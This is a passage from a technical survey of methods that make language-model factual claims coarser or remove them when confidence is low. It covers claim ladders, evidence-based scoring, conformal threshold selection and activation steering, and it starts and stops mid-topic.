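The closest equivalent comes from image search. In *WIDE* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model finds an image by writing its code, a sequence of nine tokens. The first token gives the type of item, and the others describe it from coarse to fine. A short text query doesn't specify many of the finer features, so an ordinary decoder has to guess them. *WIDE* first measures the model's average entropy at each position in the code over the training data. During a search, if the entropy at a position is above that average, the decoder writes a wildcard that matches any token. A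 later step ranks the images that fit.

This works because each position in the code has a fixed level of detail, so a token's position determines how specific it is. Although ordinary sentences have no such positions, a model could imitate them by writing a date as the year, then the month, then the day, and stopping when its entropy became too high. The probability of "1958" would then be the model's confidence in the year, with no need to add up the probabilities of 365 separate days. No published method appears to do this for ordinary text, and the decoding methods that do choose a level of detail work on whole answers.

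## Replacing uncertain claims in long answers

Response aggregation picks one level of detail for one answer, which suits a question about a birthplace. A biography needs many such choices. Goren and colleagues counted about 50 atomic claims in the average biography written by the models they tested, and a model may be much more likely to get one claim right than the next. If each of 50 claims independently had a 95% chance of being right, only about 8% of biographies would be free of errors. A system that can only accept or reject the whole text would have to discard nearly every biography or let errors through in nearly every one.

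The simplest alternative to replacing doubtful claims is to delete them, but this can leave very little. In one test, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a filter to delete doubtful claims from GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions that require facts from several documents. The target was for 95% of answers to be fully supported. The filtered answers reached 97.2%, but empty answers counted as fully supported, and only 10.8% of answers had any claims left. By subtraction, about 74% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) used the same target and included the newer GPT-6 Luna. Between 17% and 60% of answers kept at least one claim, depending on the model and the questions.

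Deleting a claim also discards any part of it that is correct. If a date has the right year but the wrong day, for example, a less specific version would keep the year. But accuracy alone can't show whether replacing claims is better than deleting them, because generic answers also score well on factuality, as *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) points out.

### One sentence, step by step

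Goren and colleagues call their method *atom-wise selective abstraction*. They illustrate the need for it with the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". A model might be sure of her nationality, profession and birth year, but unsure of the day.

The model first writes its answer as usual. A second prompt has it split the answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact about one subject. The Earhart sentence becomes "Amelia Earhart was American", "Amelia Earhart was an aviator" and "Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897". Each claim repeats her name so it makes sense by itself.

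The model then reads the full list of claims and gives each a confidence score from 0 to 100. Suppose it gives 99 to the nationality and the profession and 60 to the date of birth, and the threshold is 85. (These scores and the ones below are invented for illustration.) The first two claims stay as they are because their scores are above the threshold.

The model writes a series of increasingly general versions of the claim about the date. Its instructions are to generalize the detail it is least sure of, make each step as small as possible, and check that each version follows from the one before. It stops when another step would make the claim trivial, then scores all the versions.

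| Version of the claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Born on July 24, 1897 | 60 |
| Born in July 1897 | 70 |
| Born in 1897 | 90 |
| Born in the 1890s | 96 |
| Born in the 19th century | 99 |

The system keeps the finest version that passes. If a₀ is the original claim, a₁, a₂ and so on are the coarser versions, κ is the confidence and θ is the threshold, it chooses

j* = min { j : κ(aⱼ) > θ },

and drops the claim if no version passes. With a threshold of 85 it keeps "born in 1897", and with a threshold of 95 it keeps "born in the 1890s".

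In the last step, the model turns the chosen claims back into continuous text without adding anything, which gives "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in 1897". Earhart was born on July 24, so this edit would remove a correct day and month. Deleting the whole claim would have removed the year as well.

The method only works if each version in a ladder follows from the one before it, because a version that doesn't follow from the original claim can be false even when the original is true. Goren and colleagues checked 150 ladders by hand, 582 steps in total. In 96.2% of the steps, the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it. The other 22 steps either changed a different part of the claim or didn't follow, so at most 22 of the 150 ladders had a fault.

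The same model does every step, and the method requires no training or access to the model's internals, but it keeps errors the model is confident about. In gpt-oss-20b's biography of George Cukor, the draft gave his date of birth as August 4, 1899. A threshold of 75 changed this to "the 1890s", which is correct, since he was born on July 7, 1899. But the edited text still gave his date of death as August 11, 1993, more than ten years too late. A threshold of 98 removed the false date of death, but it also removed 82% of the original information and left sentences such as "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

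### Comparisons with deletion and free rewriting

Goren and colleagues tested the method on five models: GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b, and the 30-billion- and 4-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Qwen3. The models answered 36 prompts from FactScore, which contains requests for biographies, and 76 from LongFact, which contains detailed questions about people, events and other things in 38 subject areas. The seven baselines included deletion, the DRAG aggregation prompt, a prompt asking for a suitable level of detail, and several kinds of self-revision, in which the model edits its own draft.

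The main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate across levels of coverage. For gpt-oss-120b's biographies, the area was about 60% with deletion and 44% with ladders. Across the five models, ladders reduced the area relative to deletion by an average of 20.68% on FactScore and 13.24% on LongFact, and they reduced it in all ten combinations of model and dataset.

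The advantage of ladders over deletion doesn't seem to depend on how the system measures confidence. When Goren and colleagues replaced stated confidence with average log-probability for gpt-oss-120b's biographies, both methods did worse, but ladders still had a 26.8% smaller area than deletion, compared with 26.3% before.

Free rewriting, a form of self-revision, is a harder baseline to beat. The model receives one claim with its confidence score and rewrites or removes whatever it is unsure of, with no ladder and no scoring of the result. Compared with this baseline, ladders reduced the area by an average of 7.13% on FactScore and 8.28% on LongFact. For gpt-oss-120b's biographies, however, the area was 0.36% larger with ladders.

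These smaller gains suggest that much of the benefit comes from replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one, however the system does it. But the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable, because each comparison uses only the range of coverage that both methods reach. For gpt-oss-120b's biographies, the area under the ladder method's curve is about 44 in the comparison with deletion and about 17 in the comparison with free rewriting, so free rewriting evidently covers only part of the range. Ladders therefore also give a developer more control, since raising the threshold keeps removing detail beyond the point where free rewriting stops. The Cukor biography suggests, though, that the far end of that range is of little use.

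The study's margins of error are probably too narrow. Goren and colleagues computed them by resampling individual claims, but claims from the same biography tend to be right or wrong together, and there were only 36 biographies.

Prompts that asked the model to adjust or revise a whole answer at once did worse than ladders. In an earlier version of the study, with six open models, ladders had an error rate 9 to 11 percentage points lower than the prompt asking for a suitable level of detail, at equal coverage, and about 12 points lower than a prompt telling the model to revise its whole draft. The one exception was Llama 3.3 70B, whose biographies were slightly more accurate with the level-of-detail prompt. Adding a confidence threshold of 10%, 50% or 90% to the prompt made little difference, and errors didn't fall consistently as the threshold rose. A model apparently can't apply a numerical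 threshold to dozens of claims while it writes, even though it can score the same claims when they are presented in a list.

### Time and coherence

Writing and scoring ladders for dozens of claims takes time. Goren and colleagues measured the delay on ten biographies, processing the claims in parallel on one graphics processor, and compared it with the delay from having the model reason longer before writing.

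| Method | gpt-oss-120b: wrong claims | Information kept | Time | gpt-oss-20b: wrong claims | Information kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 81% | 100% | 109 s | 92% | 100% | 9 s |
| High reasoning effort | 79% | 100% | 231 s | 80% | 100% | 89 s |
| Low effort, ladders, threshold 20 | 76% | 92% | 281 s | 80% | 63% | 80 s |
| Low effort, ladders, threshold 50 | 71% | 84% | 281 s | 75% | 47% | 80 s |
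| Low effort, ladders, threshold 80 | 64% | 76% | 281 s | 64% | 36% | 80 s |

Ladders made gpt-oss-120b about two and a half times slower and gpt-oss-20b about nine times slower. For the larger model, ladders were a much better use of the extra time than longer reasoning, which barely changed the error rate. For the smaller model, high reasoning effort reached the same 80% error rate as ladders with a threshold of 20, in about the same time and without giving up any information. A developer using a small model should therefore try longer reasoning first. Ladders and longer reasoning can presumably be combined, but this test used ladders only with low reasoning effort.

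The error rates in the table are high partly because the fact-checking program counts a claim as wrong whenever Wikipedia doesn't support it. Even so, the edited biographies are far from reliable. At a threshold of 80, nearly two-thirds of the remaining claims in both models' biographies failed the check.

Rebuilding the text seems to introduce few errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, compared 500 rebuilt answers with the lists of claims they were built from. It rated 95.6% of the claims as fully preserved, 2.0% as partly preserved, 2.1% as missing and 0.2% as distorted. This test only covered claims on the lists, so it can't detect claims added during rewriting.

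The system can also make an unchanged claim misleading by removing a neighbouring one. In one of Goren and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-30B wrote that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a fundraising campaign for the ALS Association, raised $115 million in eight weeks and a further $2.8 million during the 2010s. With a threshold of 90, the edited answer mentions only the $2.8 million. The $115 million figure was correct, and without it the smaller sum reads like the total.

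Such cases may be rare. Goren and colleagues searched ten biographies by gpt-oss-120b for claims that depend on another claim for their meaning, and found 114 such links among 619 claims. In 15 of them, some threshold changed or removed the supporting claim but left the dependent one as it was. Only four of these left a claim that readers couldn't interpret properly. However, this count could miss errors like the one in the sentence about $2.8 million, because it included only claims that became unclear, and that sentence is clear.

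### Whether readers prefer the edited answer

An edited answer may have a lower error rate at equal coverage and still be worse than the original, which has more detail. To test this, Goren and colleagues showed 100 pairs of answers, one edited and one original, to GPT-5.6 Sol without saying which was which. The model chose the answer it judged more useful to the person asking, and could check facts on the web. It judged each pair three times, and the majority decided.

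The edited answer won in 58 pairs, the original in 21, and 21 were ties. A person also judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority on 25. That is reasonable agreement, but the result is still based mostly on one model's judgments of what readers want.

For the four open models together, the edited answer won 55 comparisons and lost 9, but for GPT-5.2 it won 3 and lost 12. In many of the losses, the two answers were about equally correct and the original had more detail or better organization.

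This is surprising because GPT-5.2 had the largest improvement over deletion on biographies, at roughly 35%. But a percentage improvement can be large when there is little to improve. The area under GPT-5.2's curve fell from roughly 12 to 7, compared with 60 to 44 for gpt-oss-120b. The improvement is also measured against deletion, and ladders can be a much better way to edit than deletion but still be worse than leaving a good answer alone. With only 20 pairs per model, the exact proportions are uncertain, but the direction makes sense because edits remove correct detail more often when a model makes fewer errors. Models released since GPT-5.2 may need editing only on subjects where they still make many errors.

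### Scoring claims against evidence

Huang and colleagues' method, *compositional selective specificity*, gives each claim only one coarser version. A scoring program then estimates how well the available evidence supports each version, combining a language model's judgment with simple features such as shared words and names. Goren and colleagues' score measures the model's own confidence, whereas this one measures support in a set of documents, so a claim can pass or fail regardless of how confident the model is in it.

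In their example, a draft gives the place and year two parties signed an agreement. The evidence confirms Geneva but not the year, so the system keeps the place and removes the year. Chain-of-verification, an older method that Huang and colleagues cite, also checks a draft after the model has written it. Such checks identify doubtful claims, but a system still has to decide how much of each to keep.

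In the main test, GPT-5.4 answered all 2,280 LongFact prompts, producing 11,705 claims. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of editing these same drafts. One version of their method used fixed thresholds, and another used thresholds chosen on separate prompts. In the table, precision is the share of stated claims that the evidence supports. Utility is their overcommitment-aware score, which gives a supported coarse claim 0.6 points and an unsupported claim −1.

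| Method | Claims stated | Precision | Specificity kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| Whole-answer abstention | 7,365 | 0.983 | 0.629 | 0.607 |
| Deletion | 10,823 | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Coarser versions, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 0.993 | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| Coarser versions, chosen thresholds | 11,085 | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.913 |
| Ideal policy with the answer key | 11,056 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.936 |

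Accepting or rejecting whole answers scored well below no editing. It raised precision about as much as the claim-by-claim methods but discarded more than a third of the detail. With chosen thresholds, the full method raised precision from 0.923 to 0.987 and kept 0.938 of the specificity. Deletion had a utility of 0.902, close to the full method's 0.913.

### Coarser wording or fewer bad claims

We can work out from Huang and colleagues' totals how often their system used a coarser version of a claim. Each coarser version lowers the specificity kept by 0.4 of a claim, so with chosen thresholds the system must have stated about 260 coarse claims and 10,824 original ones. Deletion kept 10,823 original claims. The two methods therefore seem to have kept nearly the same original claims and to differ only in their handling of about 260 others, which deletion removed and Huang and colleagues' system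 made coarser.

Judging by the precision figures, about 245 of those 260 coarse claims had support. They earned 0.6 points each, which, after the penalty for the other 15 or so, accounts for the whole 0.011 difference in utility. The total improvement over no editing was 0.067, so roughly five-sixths of it came from removing bad claims and one-sixth from coarser wording. Even if a coarse claim earned as much as an exact one, instead of 0.6 points, the advantage over deletion would be only about 0.02.

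Better scoring wouldn't make much difference here. The ideal policy used a coarser version for only about 250 of the roughly 900 unsupported claims, because the coarser versions of the rest were also unsupported. Adding more levels of detail might produce supported versions of more claims, but those versions might be too vague to be worth stating.

Making claims coarser too readily can do more harm than good. By the same calculation, the system with fixed thresholds coarsened about 2,100 claims, eight times as many. Most of these must already have been supported, since only about 900 claims in the drafts were unsupported. The system's utility was well below that of deletion and barely above that of the unedited drafts. In three smaller tests, two of them on a different set of questions, choosing the thresholds again gave much higher utility than keeping them fixed, but those tests did not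 include deletion.

Goren and colleagues found a much larger benefit from coarser wording, with improvements of 13% to 21% over deletion. The main reason is probably the quality of the drafts. GPT-5.4 wrote with evidence available, and 92% of its claims had support before any editing. Most of Goren and colleagues' models were weaker, and all of them wrote from memory. When most claims in a biography fail a fact check, many are still likely to be right about the decade or the country, and deleting them loses that information.

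Some of the difference may come from how Goren and colleagues count errors. Their risk measure counts every claim equally, however vague. If a draft has ten claims and four are wrong, deleting three of the wrong ones leaves one error in seven claims (14%). Replacing those three with true but vague claims leaves one error in ten (10%), which lowers the measured risk without removing any more falsehoods. Their fact-checking program may also favour coarser claims, because Wikipedia is more likely to mention that someone worked in the theatre than to name each play. A true but obscure detail can then count as an error while its coarser version counts as correct. Coverage gives vague claims less credit, which partly offsets this, but the 21% probably still overstates how many falsehoods a reader would be spared.

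*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared deleting unsupported claims, replacing them with source text, and rewriting them in 916 answers based on supplied documents. Deletion kept 64% of the text and rewriting kept 80%. According to one of the three models that judged the results, the share of answers with unsupported content fell from 91% to 65% with deletion and to 71% with rewriting. All three judges ranked deletion first, although they disagreed widely on the absolute figures. This scoring method favours deletion, because a single unsupported phrase fails an answer and longer answers have more room for one.

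The checker in Mulakkayala and colleagues' study was often wrong. Only 40% of the flagged claims that they could match to human annotations contained anything the annotators had marked as unsupported, so deletion removed more good claims than bad ones. In Huang and colleagues' test, about 87% of the deleted claims lacked support. Replacing flagged claims with coarser wording instead of deleting them can save more correct information when the checker raises many false alarms, because it keeps part of each correct claim.

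The way a system splits its text into claims also affects how much supported information deletion removes. In an example from Mulakkayala and colleagues, the claim is "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", and the source supports the prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both, while rewriting kept "She could face 15 years in prison". Deletion could also have kept the prison term if the system had split the sentence into two claims. Finer splitting doesn't help with dates and places, because no ordinary split separates the year from "July 24, 1897" or the country from a city. A system that already deletes claims reliably would therefore probably gain most by first adding ladders of less specific wordings for dates and places.

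## Setting a confidence threshold for a target error rate

Every claim-by-claim editor needs a confidence threshold, and the examples so far use round numbers such as 85 without justification. A developer is more likely to start with an error rate that users will accept, such as 10%, and then look for the threshold that achieves it.

### Why a score of 0.8 does not mean 80% correct

Because scores are often poorly calibrated, a developer who wants an error rate of at most 10% can't rely on keeping only the claims that score 0.9 or more. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, the model estimated its chance of resolving a conjecture at 62%, but it resolved only about 10% of them.

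The same confidence score can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked several models to read values off charts and state their confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged about 98, but 97% of GPT's answers were right and only 84% of Gemini's. Claude Fable 5 averaged 89 and was right 97% of the time, so scores can be too low as well as too high.

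Even for one model, the reliability of a confidence score depends on the question. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the wording of well-known books, but slightly underconfident about things it could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. The score also depends on how confidence is measured. On a ten-option multiple-choice test, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above the confidence implied by token probabilities for the same questions.

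A developer can choose the threshold using *calibration data*, a set of questions with known answers. Suppose 65% of the model's claims with confidence scores above 0.8 are right, and 90% of those with scores above 0.95. A developer who accepts a 10% error rate would set the threshold at 0.95.

The remaining problem is that a system can appear to meet its target by luck. For example, a system that is wrong 15% of the time has a 40% chance of making two errors or fewer on 20 questions, which would appear to meet a 10% target. Split conformal prediction and Learn-Then-Test are two ways to account for this chance.

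### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model guesses the year a person was born, and the system can widen the guess to a range. The developer takes 99 people whose birth years are known and records how many years each guess is off. If the 90th smallest error is six years, the system answers for a new person with the range from six years before the guess to six years after it.

This range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true year. If the new person is no different in kind from the other 99, the error for that person is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with n calibration questions and a tolerated error rate α, the rule takes the error in position

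⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The rule works even with an inaccurate model, which just gets wider ranges. It assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. Random draws from the same source meet this condition. The sets of possible answers must also be nested, so that widening an answer never turns it from right to wrong.

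For long answers, the usual version of this rule deletes claims that score below a threshold. In the procedure described in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, the developer finds the lowest threshold for each calibration answer at which every remaining claim is true, then takes the same quantile of these thresholds. A new answer then has at least a 1 − α chance of containing no false claims. This standard is demanding because one false claim counts as a failure no matter how many true ones the answer contains, which helps explain why the deletion filters described earlier left so many answers empty at a 95% target.

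### Learn-Then-Test

Language models don't reliably produce nested answers. When a model writes a vaguer version of a claim, it may add something false, so the error rate can rise with the threshold. Learn-Then-Test, a method from 2021, allows for this by testing each candidate threshold separately.

For each threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the target α. The calibration data give a p-value, an upper limit on the chance of seeing so few errors if the hypothesis were true. If the p-value is small enough after correcting for the number of thresholds tested, the developer rejects the hypothesis and may use the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05, every threshold accepted this way has a true error rate of at most α.

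The 90% in the birth-year example is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set could give, say, 85%. Learn-Then-Test limits the chance that the developer's own set was misleading, but it requires a more cautious threshold or more labelled data.

### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, use Learn-Then-Test to choose how specific an answer should be. They treat a claim as the set of possible situations in which it would be true. A vaguer claim is true in more situations, and "I don't know" rules out none. Their method has five steps:

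1. **Sample.** Llama 3 8B answers the question 100 times.
2. **Cluster.** A language model lists the distinct answers, and the system counts how many samples match each one.
3. **Build nested sets.** The first set holds only the most common answer. Each later set adds the answers most similar to those already in it, until it covers about 20 samples, then 30, and so on up to 100.
4. **Write a claim for each set.** GPT-4o writes a vaguer claim that fits every answer in the set and, as far as possible, none of the answers outside it.
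5. **Choose the level.** Learn-Then-Test finds how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover for the error rate to stay within the target.

The third step adds answers by their similarity to the most common one, because a set of similar answers is easier to describe. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the system adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019. When asked for the largest city in the United States, the system describes a set containing Los Angeles and New York but not Chicago as "a coastal city".

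In the fourth step, the prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. Without this framing, GPT-4o often left out answers that contradicted its own knowledge, so its claim no longer reflected Llama's beliefs. One researcher checked a sample of about 50 claims by hand. The claims covered 91% of the answers they were meant to cover, and 19% of the answers they covered should have been excluded. Errors like these are why the method uses Learn-Then-Test, which measures the error rate of the finished claims and doesn't need the earlier steps to be perfect.

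The method uses a lot of compute. Taking fewer samples would still give a valid guarantee, but less control over the level of detail. Jiang and colleagues found an average of 8.7 distinct answers in 20 samples and 24.5 in 100.

### Results on SimpleQA and Natural Questions

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA and on 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. They used half of each set for calibration and half for testing. On both datasets, accuracy rose as the claims covered more samples, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. Accuracy was close to the guaranteed minimum, so the system was not much vaguer than the target required.

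On SimpleQA, however, the target error rates ranged from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest guarantee allowed most answers to be wrong. SimpleQA is hard for a model of this size, and the true answer is often missing from all 100 samples. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, Llama most often answered Kyiv, which is wrong. The next claim, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong, and only "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right. A developer who set a 10% error target on these questions would probably have found no level that met it.

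Jiang and colleagues also report that Llama beat GPT-4o's 38.2% accuracy on SimpleQA by answering less specifically. The comparison is unfair because GPT-4o's score comes from the benchmark's ordinary grading, while Llama's grader accepted any true generalization. The grader's instructions give "Somebody wrote it" as an acceptable answer to the question of who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. GPT-4o would presumably also have scored higher with vaguer answers and Llama's grader.

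The comparison with abstention is more informative because both systems used the same 100 samples. The abstaining system gave Llama's most common answer if enough samples agreed and otherwise declined. On SimpleQA, the vaguer claims were much more accurate than the answers the abstaining system gave, and the system making them still responded to every question. On Natural Questions, abstaining more did not steadily improve accuracy. However, the researchers had to match the systems on different quantities. They compared a system that declines 60% of questions with one whose claims cover 60% of samples on average, and readers may not regard these as equal losses.

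To measure that loss, Jiang and colleagues estimated how surprising each claim would be to someone who had read only the question. This measure fell smoothly as the claims covered more samples. When they asked Llama to make its own answers vaguer to reach a stated level of confidence, the measure dropped quickly, often because the model replaced a name with "someone" or "something".

### True answers that are no use

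To avoid taking 100 samples for every claim, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to do the rewriting in one step. They used 3,770 examples from the two question sets, each pairing a claim with a vaguer version and a confidence level from "would guess" to "certain". They then applied the rewriter to atomic claims from biographies, which were not in its training data. All three trained versions raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, and raised it more when the prompt specified a higher confidence level. Llama without this training did not follow the requested level consistently.

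Some of the rewrites are what a reader would want. "Kadegaon is located in the Kolhapur district" becomes "located in a district of Maharashtra, India" at a high level of confidence. The founding date of the United States stays exact at every level shown. But the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994 becomes "born in the year 1994" and, at the next level, "born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The number of one-day international matches the cricketer Carl Rackemann played becomes "a positive integer".

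A grader that only looks for contradictions would probably accept both, but readers would learn nothing from either. The birthdate claim may come from how the training data describe sets of answers. A handful of unrelated dates has no natural description, so the model that writes the claim has to invent one. A fixed hierarchy of month, year and decade would avoid this for dates.

The guarantee covers only what the developer counts as an error. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that lenient definitions of correctness can admit incomplete or misleading answers. Learn-Then-Test works with any definition, so a developer could count an answer as an error if it is false or vaguer than, say, a decade. The system would then need to abstain when no answer qualified, as in Ackerman and Goldsmith's model. The rewriter alone has no guarantee on biographies,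 because the calibration covered the full method and used other questions.

Applying the threshold while the model writes, instead of editing afterwards, may also preserve more useful content. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) does this by favouring whole answers whose claims score well. The method's accuracy stayed close to the target, and its answers were more useful than those produced by deleting claims, especially where claims depended on each other.

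### A quantile of critical thresholds

Goren and colleagues apply the quantile rule to single claims. For each calibration claim, they find the *critical threshold*, the lowest threshold at which the version the system selects is correct. Suppose a draft says George Cukor was born on August 4, 1899, but the true date is July 7. The full date has a confidence of 60, "August 1899" has 70 and "1899" has 80. A version must score above the threshold to pass, so the critical threshold is 70. A claim that was correct in the draft has a critical threshold of 0.

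The developer then sorts the critical thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With 999 claims and a target of 20%, this is the 800th. If at least 800 of the claims were correct in the draft, the threshold is 0 and the system doesn't need to edit anything.

The theorem of Goren and colleagues also gives how far the true error rate is likely to be from the target. With a 20% target and 1,000 calibration claims, the true rate should be within about 2.5 percentage points of the target in 95% of calibrations. With 100 claims, the margin is about 8 points. But the theorem assumes that claims are exchangeable, and claims from one biography tend to be right or wrong together, so the margin for 1,000 claims from 20 biographies is wider than 2.5 points.

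The theorem also measures errors as a share of all the claims in the draft, including any the system drops. A dropped claim presumably counts as correct, since it can't be false. If a system drops 30 of 100 claims and 20 of the remaining 70 are wrong, it meets a 20% target even though 29% of the claims the reader sees are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* addresses the equivalent problem for whole answers by controlling the error rate among the answers a system actually gives.

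Goren and colleagues tested the rule 100 times for each model and dataset, each time calibrating on a random 30% of the prompts. For LongFact, that is only about 23 prompts. The average error rate was close to the target, although individual runs varied. The labels came from their fact-checking program, so the rule controls the rate of claims that fail this program's check.

### An upper bound on unsupported claims

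Huang and colleagues use two confidence thresholds, one for keeping a claim as written and a lower one for using its coarser version. They try many pairs of thresholds on calibration data, and for each pair they count the stated claims, n, and the unsupported ones among them, k. They then compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), which is the highest true error rate still reasonably compatible with seeing only k errors. Among the pairs whose bound is below the target error rate, α = 0.10, they choose the one with the highest utility.

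Suppose a pair leads the system to state 100 claims, of which 4 are unsupported. The bound is the error rate p at which 4 or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(100, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to 4,

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i claims out of 100. The solution is p = 8.9%, so the pair qualifies. With 5 unsupported claims the bound is 10.2%, and the pair fails. A measured error rate of 5% is therefore too high to establish a true rate below 10% with this much data. With 1,000 claims, the rule would accept up to about 84 unsupported ones, or 8.4%.

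If the true error rate were 10%, a set of 100 claims would contain 4 or fewer errors only 2.4% of the time, and 5 or fewer 5.8% of the time. Learn-Then-Test uses p-values like these, but Huang and colleagues don't correct for the number of pairs they try. If 40 pairs all had a true error rate of 10% and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would qualify by luck would be about 62%. Real pairs share most of their claims, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of pairs. With 40 pairs and 100 claims, a pair could then have at most one unsupported claim. Huang and colleagues therefore describe their procedure as a conservative rule, not a full guarantee.

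The limit probably made no difference in their main test, so the utility score must have determined the thresholds. Only 7.7% of the claims in the unedited drafts lacked support, so keeping every claim would almost certainly have met the limit.

### Fixed thresholds that were too cautious

Huang and colleagues also compared calibrated thresholds with fixed thresholds of 0.78 for the original claim and 0.58 for the coarser version. They ran three pilots, one on LongFact and two on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Each pilot used 30 prompts to fit the scorer, 30 to choose the thresholds and 140 for testing. The counts of original, coarser and unsupported claims in the table follow from the totals they report.

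| Pilot | Thresholds | Kept as written | Made coarser | Unsupported | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, GPT-5.4 | Fixed | 35 | 686 | 3 | 0.584 |
| LongFact, GPT-5.4 | Calibrated | 695 | 29 | 5 | 0.929 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.4 | Fixed | 116 | 293 | 7 | 0.596 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.4 | Calibrated | 414 | 15 | 9 | 0.862 |
| HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed | 232 | 390 | 4 | 0.708 |
| HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Calibrated | 593 | 35 | 6 | 0.930 |

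In each pilot, the fixed thresholds avoided only two more unsupported claims than the calibrated ones, but they made hundreds more claims coarser. On LongFact, they left only 35 of 757 claims as written. Nearly all of the 757 had support, so the scorer must often have given well-supported claims scores below 0.78. A threshold that sounds moderate can therefore make almost all of a system's claims vague, and a developer who looked only at the error rate would not notice.

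### Averages and changing questions

All these guarantees apply to an average over questions. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calls the standard guarantee *marginal*, meaning that it does not apply to any particular question. Suppose 80% of questions are about famous people and the system answers 97.5% of them correctly, but it answers only 60% of questions about obscure people correctly. The system meets a 90% accuracy target on average, but someone who asks only about obscure people gets wrong answers 40% of the time. A developer can calibrate separately for each group, but this requires enough labelled questions about obscure people, for whom labels are hardest to get.

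The guarantees also weaken when the questions or the model change. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* reports a test in which Qwen3-4B wrote and scored the answers but the calibration claims came from GPT-4. Accuracy could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on mathematics problems. In another test, the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored accuracy to the target but left many more answers empty. This remedy requires knowing roughly how many false claims to expect.

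A smaller change in the questions may do less harm. When Goren and colleagues chose thresholds on LongFact and used them on biographies, the average error rate roughly matched the target, particularly for low targets, though the match was worse than on LongFact. Both datasets ask for long factual answers, and the same models answered both. A developer who switches to a new model should assume that the old threshold no longer holds. On the chart questions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same average confidence, but their accuracy differed by 13 percentage points.

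## Steering the model's internal activations

A developer who has a model's weights can also change its activations while it writes an answer. This technique, *activation steering*, can make a model express more doubt or refuse more questions, and in principle it could make answers less specific. It takes little extra compute and no new training. Customers of commercial models generally can't use it because they can't access the activations.

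### Making and applying a steering vector

A steering vector usually comes from two sets of examples, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. A program runs the model on both sets and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token of the question. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it).

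When the model answers a new question, the program replaces the activation h at that layer with

h + αv,

where α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes away from it.

The choice of examples matters because v contains every average difference between the two sets, including accidental ones. If the doubtful examples were mostly about chemistry and the confident ones about sport, v would partly reflect the difference in topic. Miao and Ungar avoided this by putting each question to the model with 11 different notes about how confident to be, then subtracting low-confidence from high-confidence activations within each question. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, showed the model both answers as options in one multiple-choice prompt, so the two examples differed only in the final letter. This worked more consistently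 than contrasting two full answers of different length and wording. However, the vector then comes from a format the model won't use when it answers. Kumaran and colleagues instead took their confidence vector from the same task they later steered.

Developers usually choose the layer and strength by trying several on held-out questions. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours such as personality traits and writing styles, found that the effect rises with strength and then falls. It also found that a wide separation between the two sets of activations doesn't predict successful steering, so an accurate probe for a behaviour may give a poor steering vector.

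### Raising expressed doubt to match disagreement

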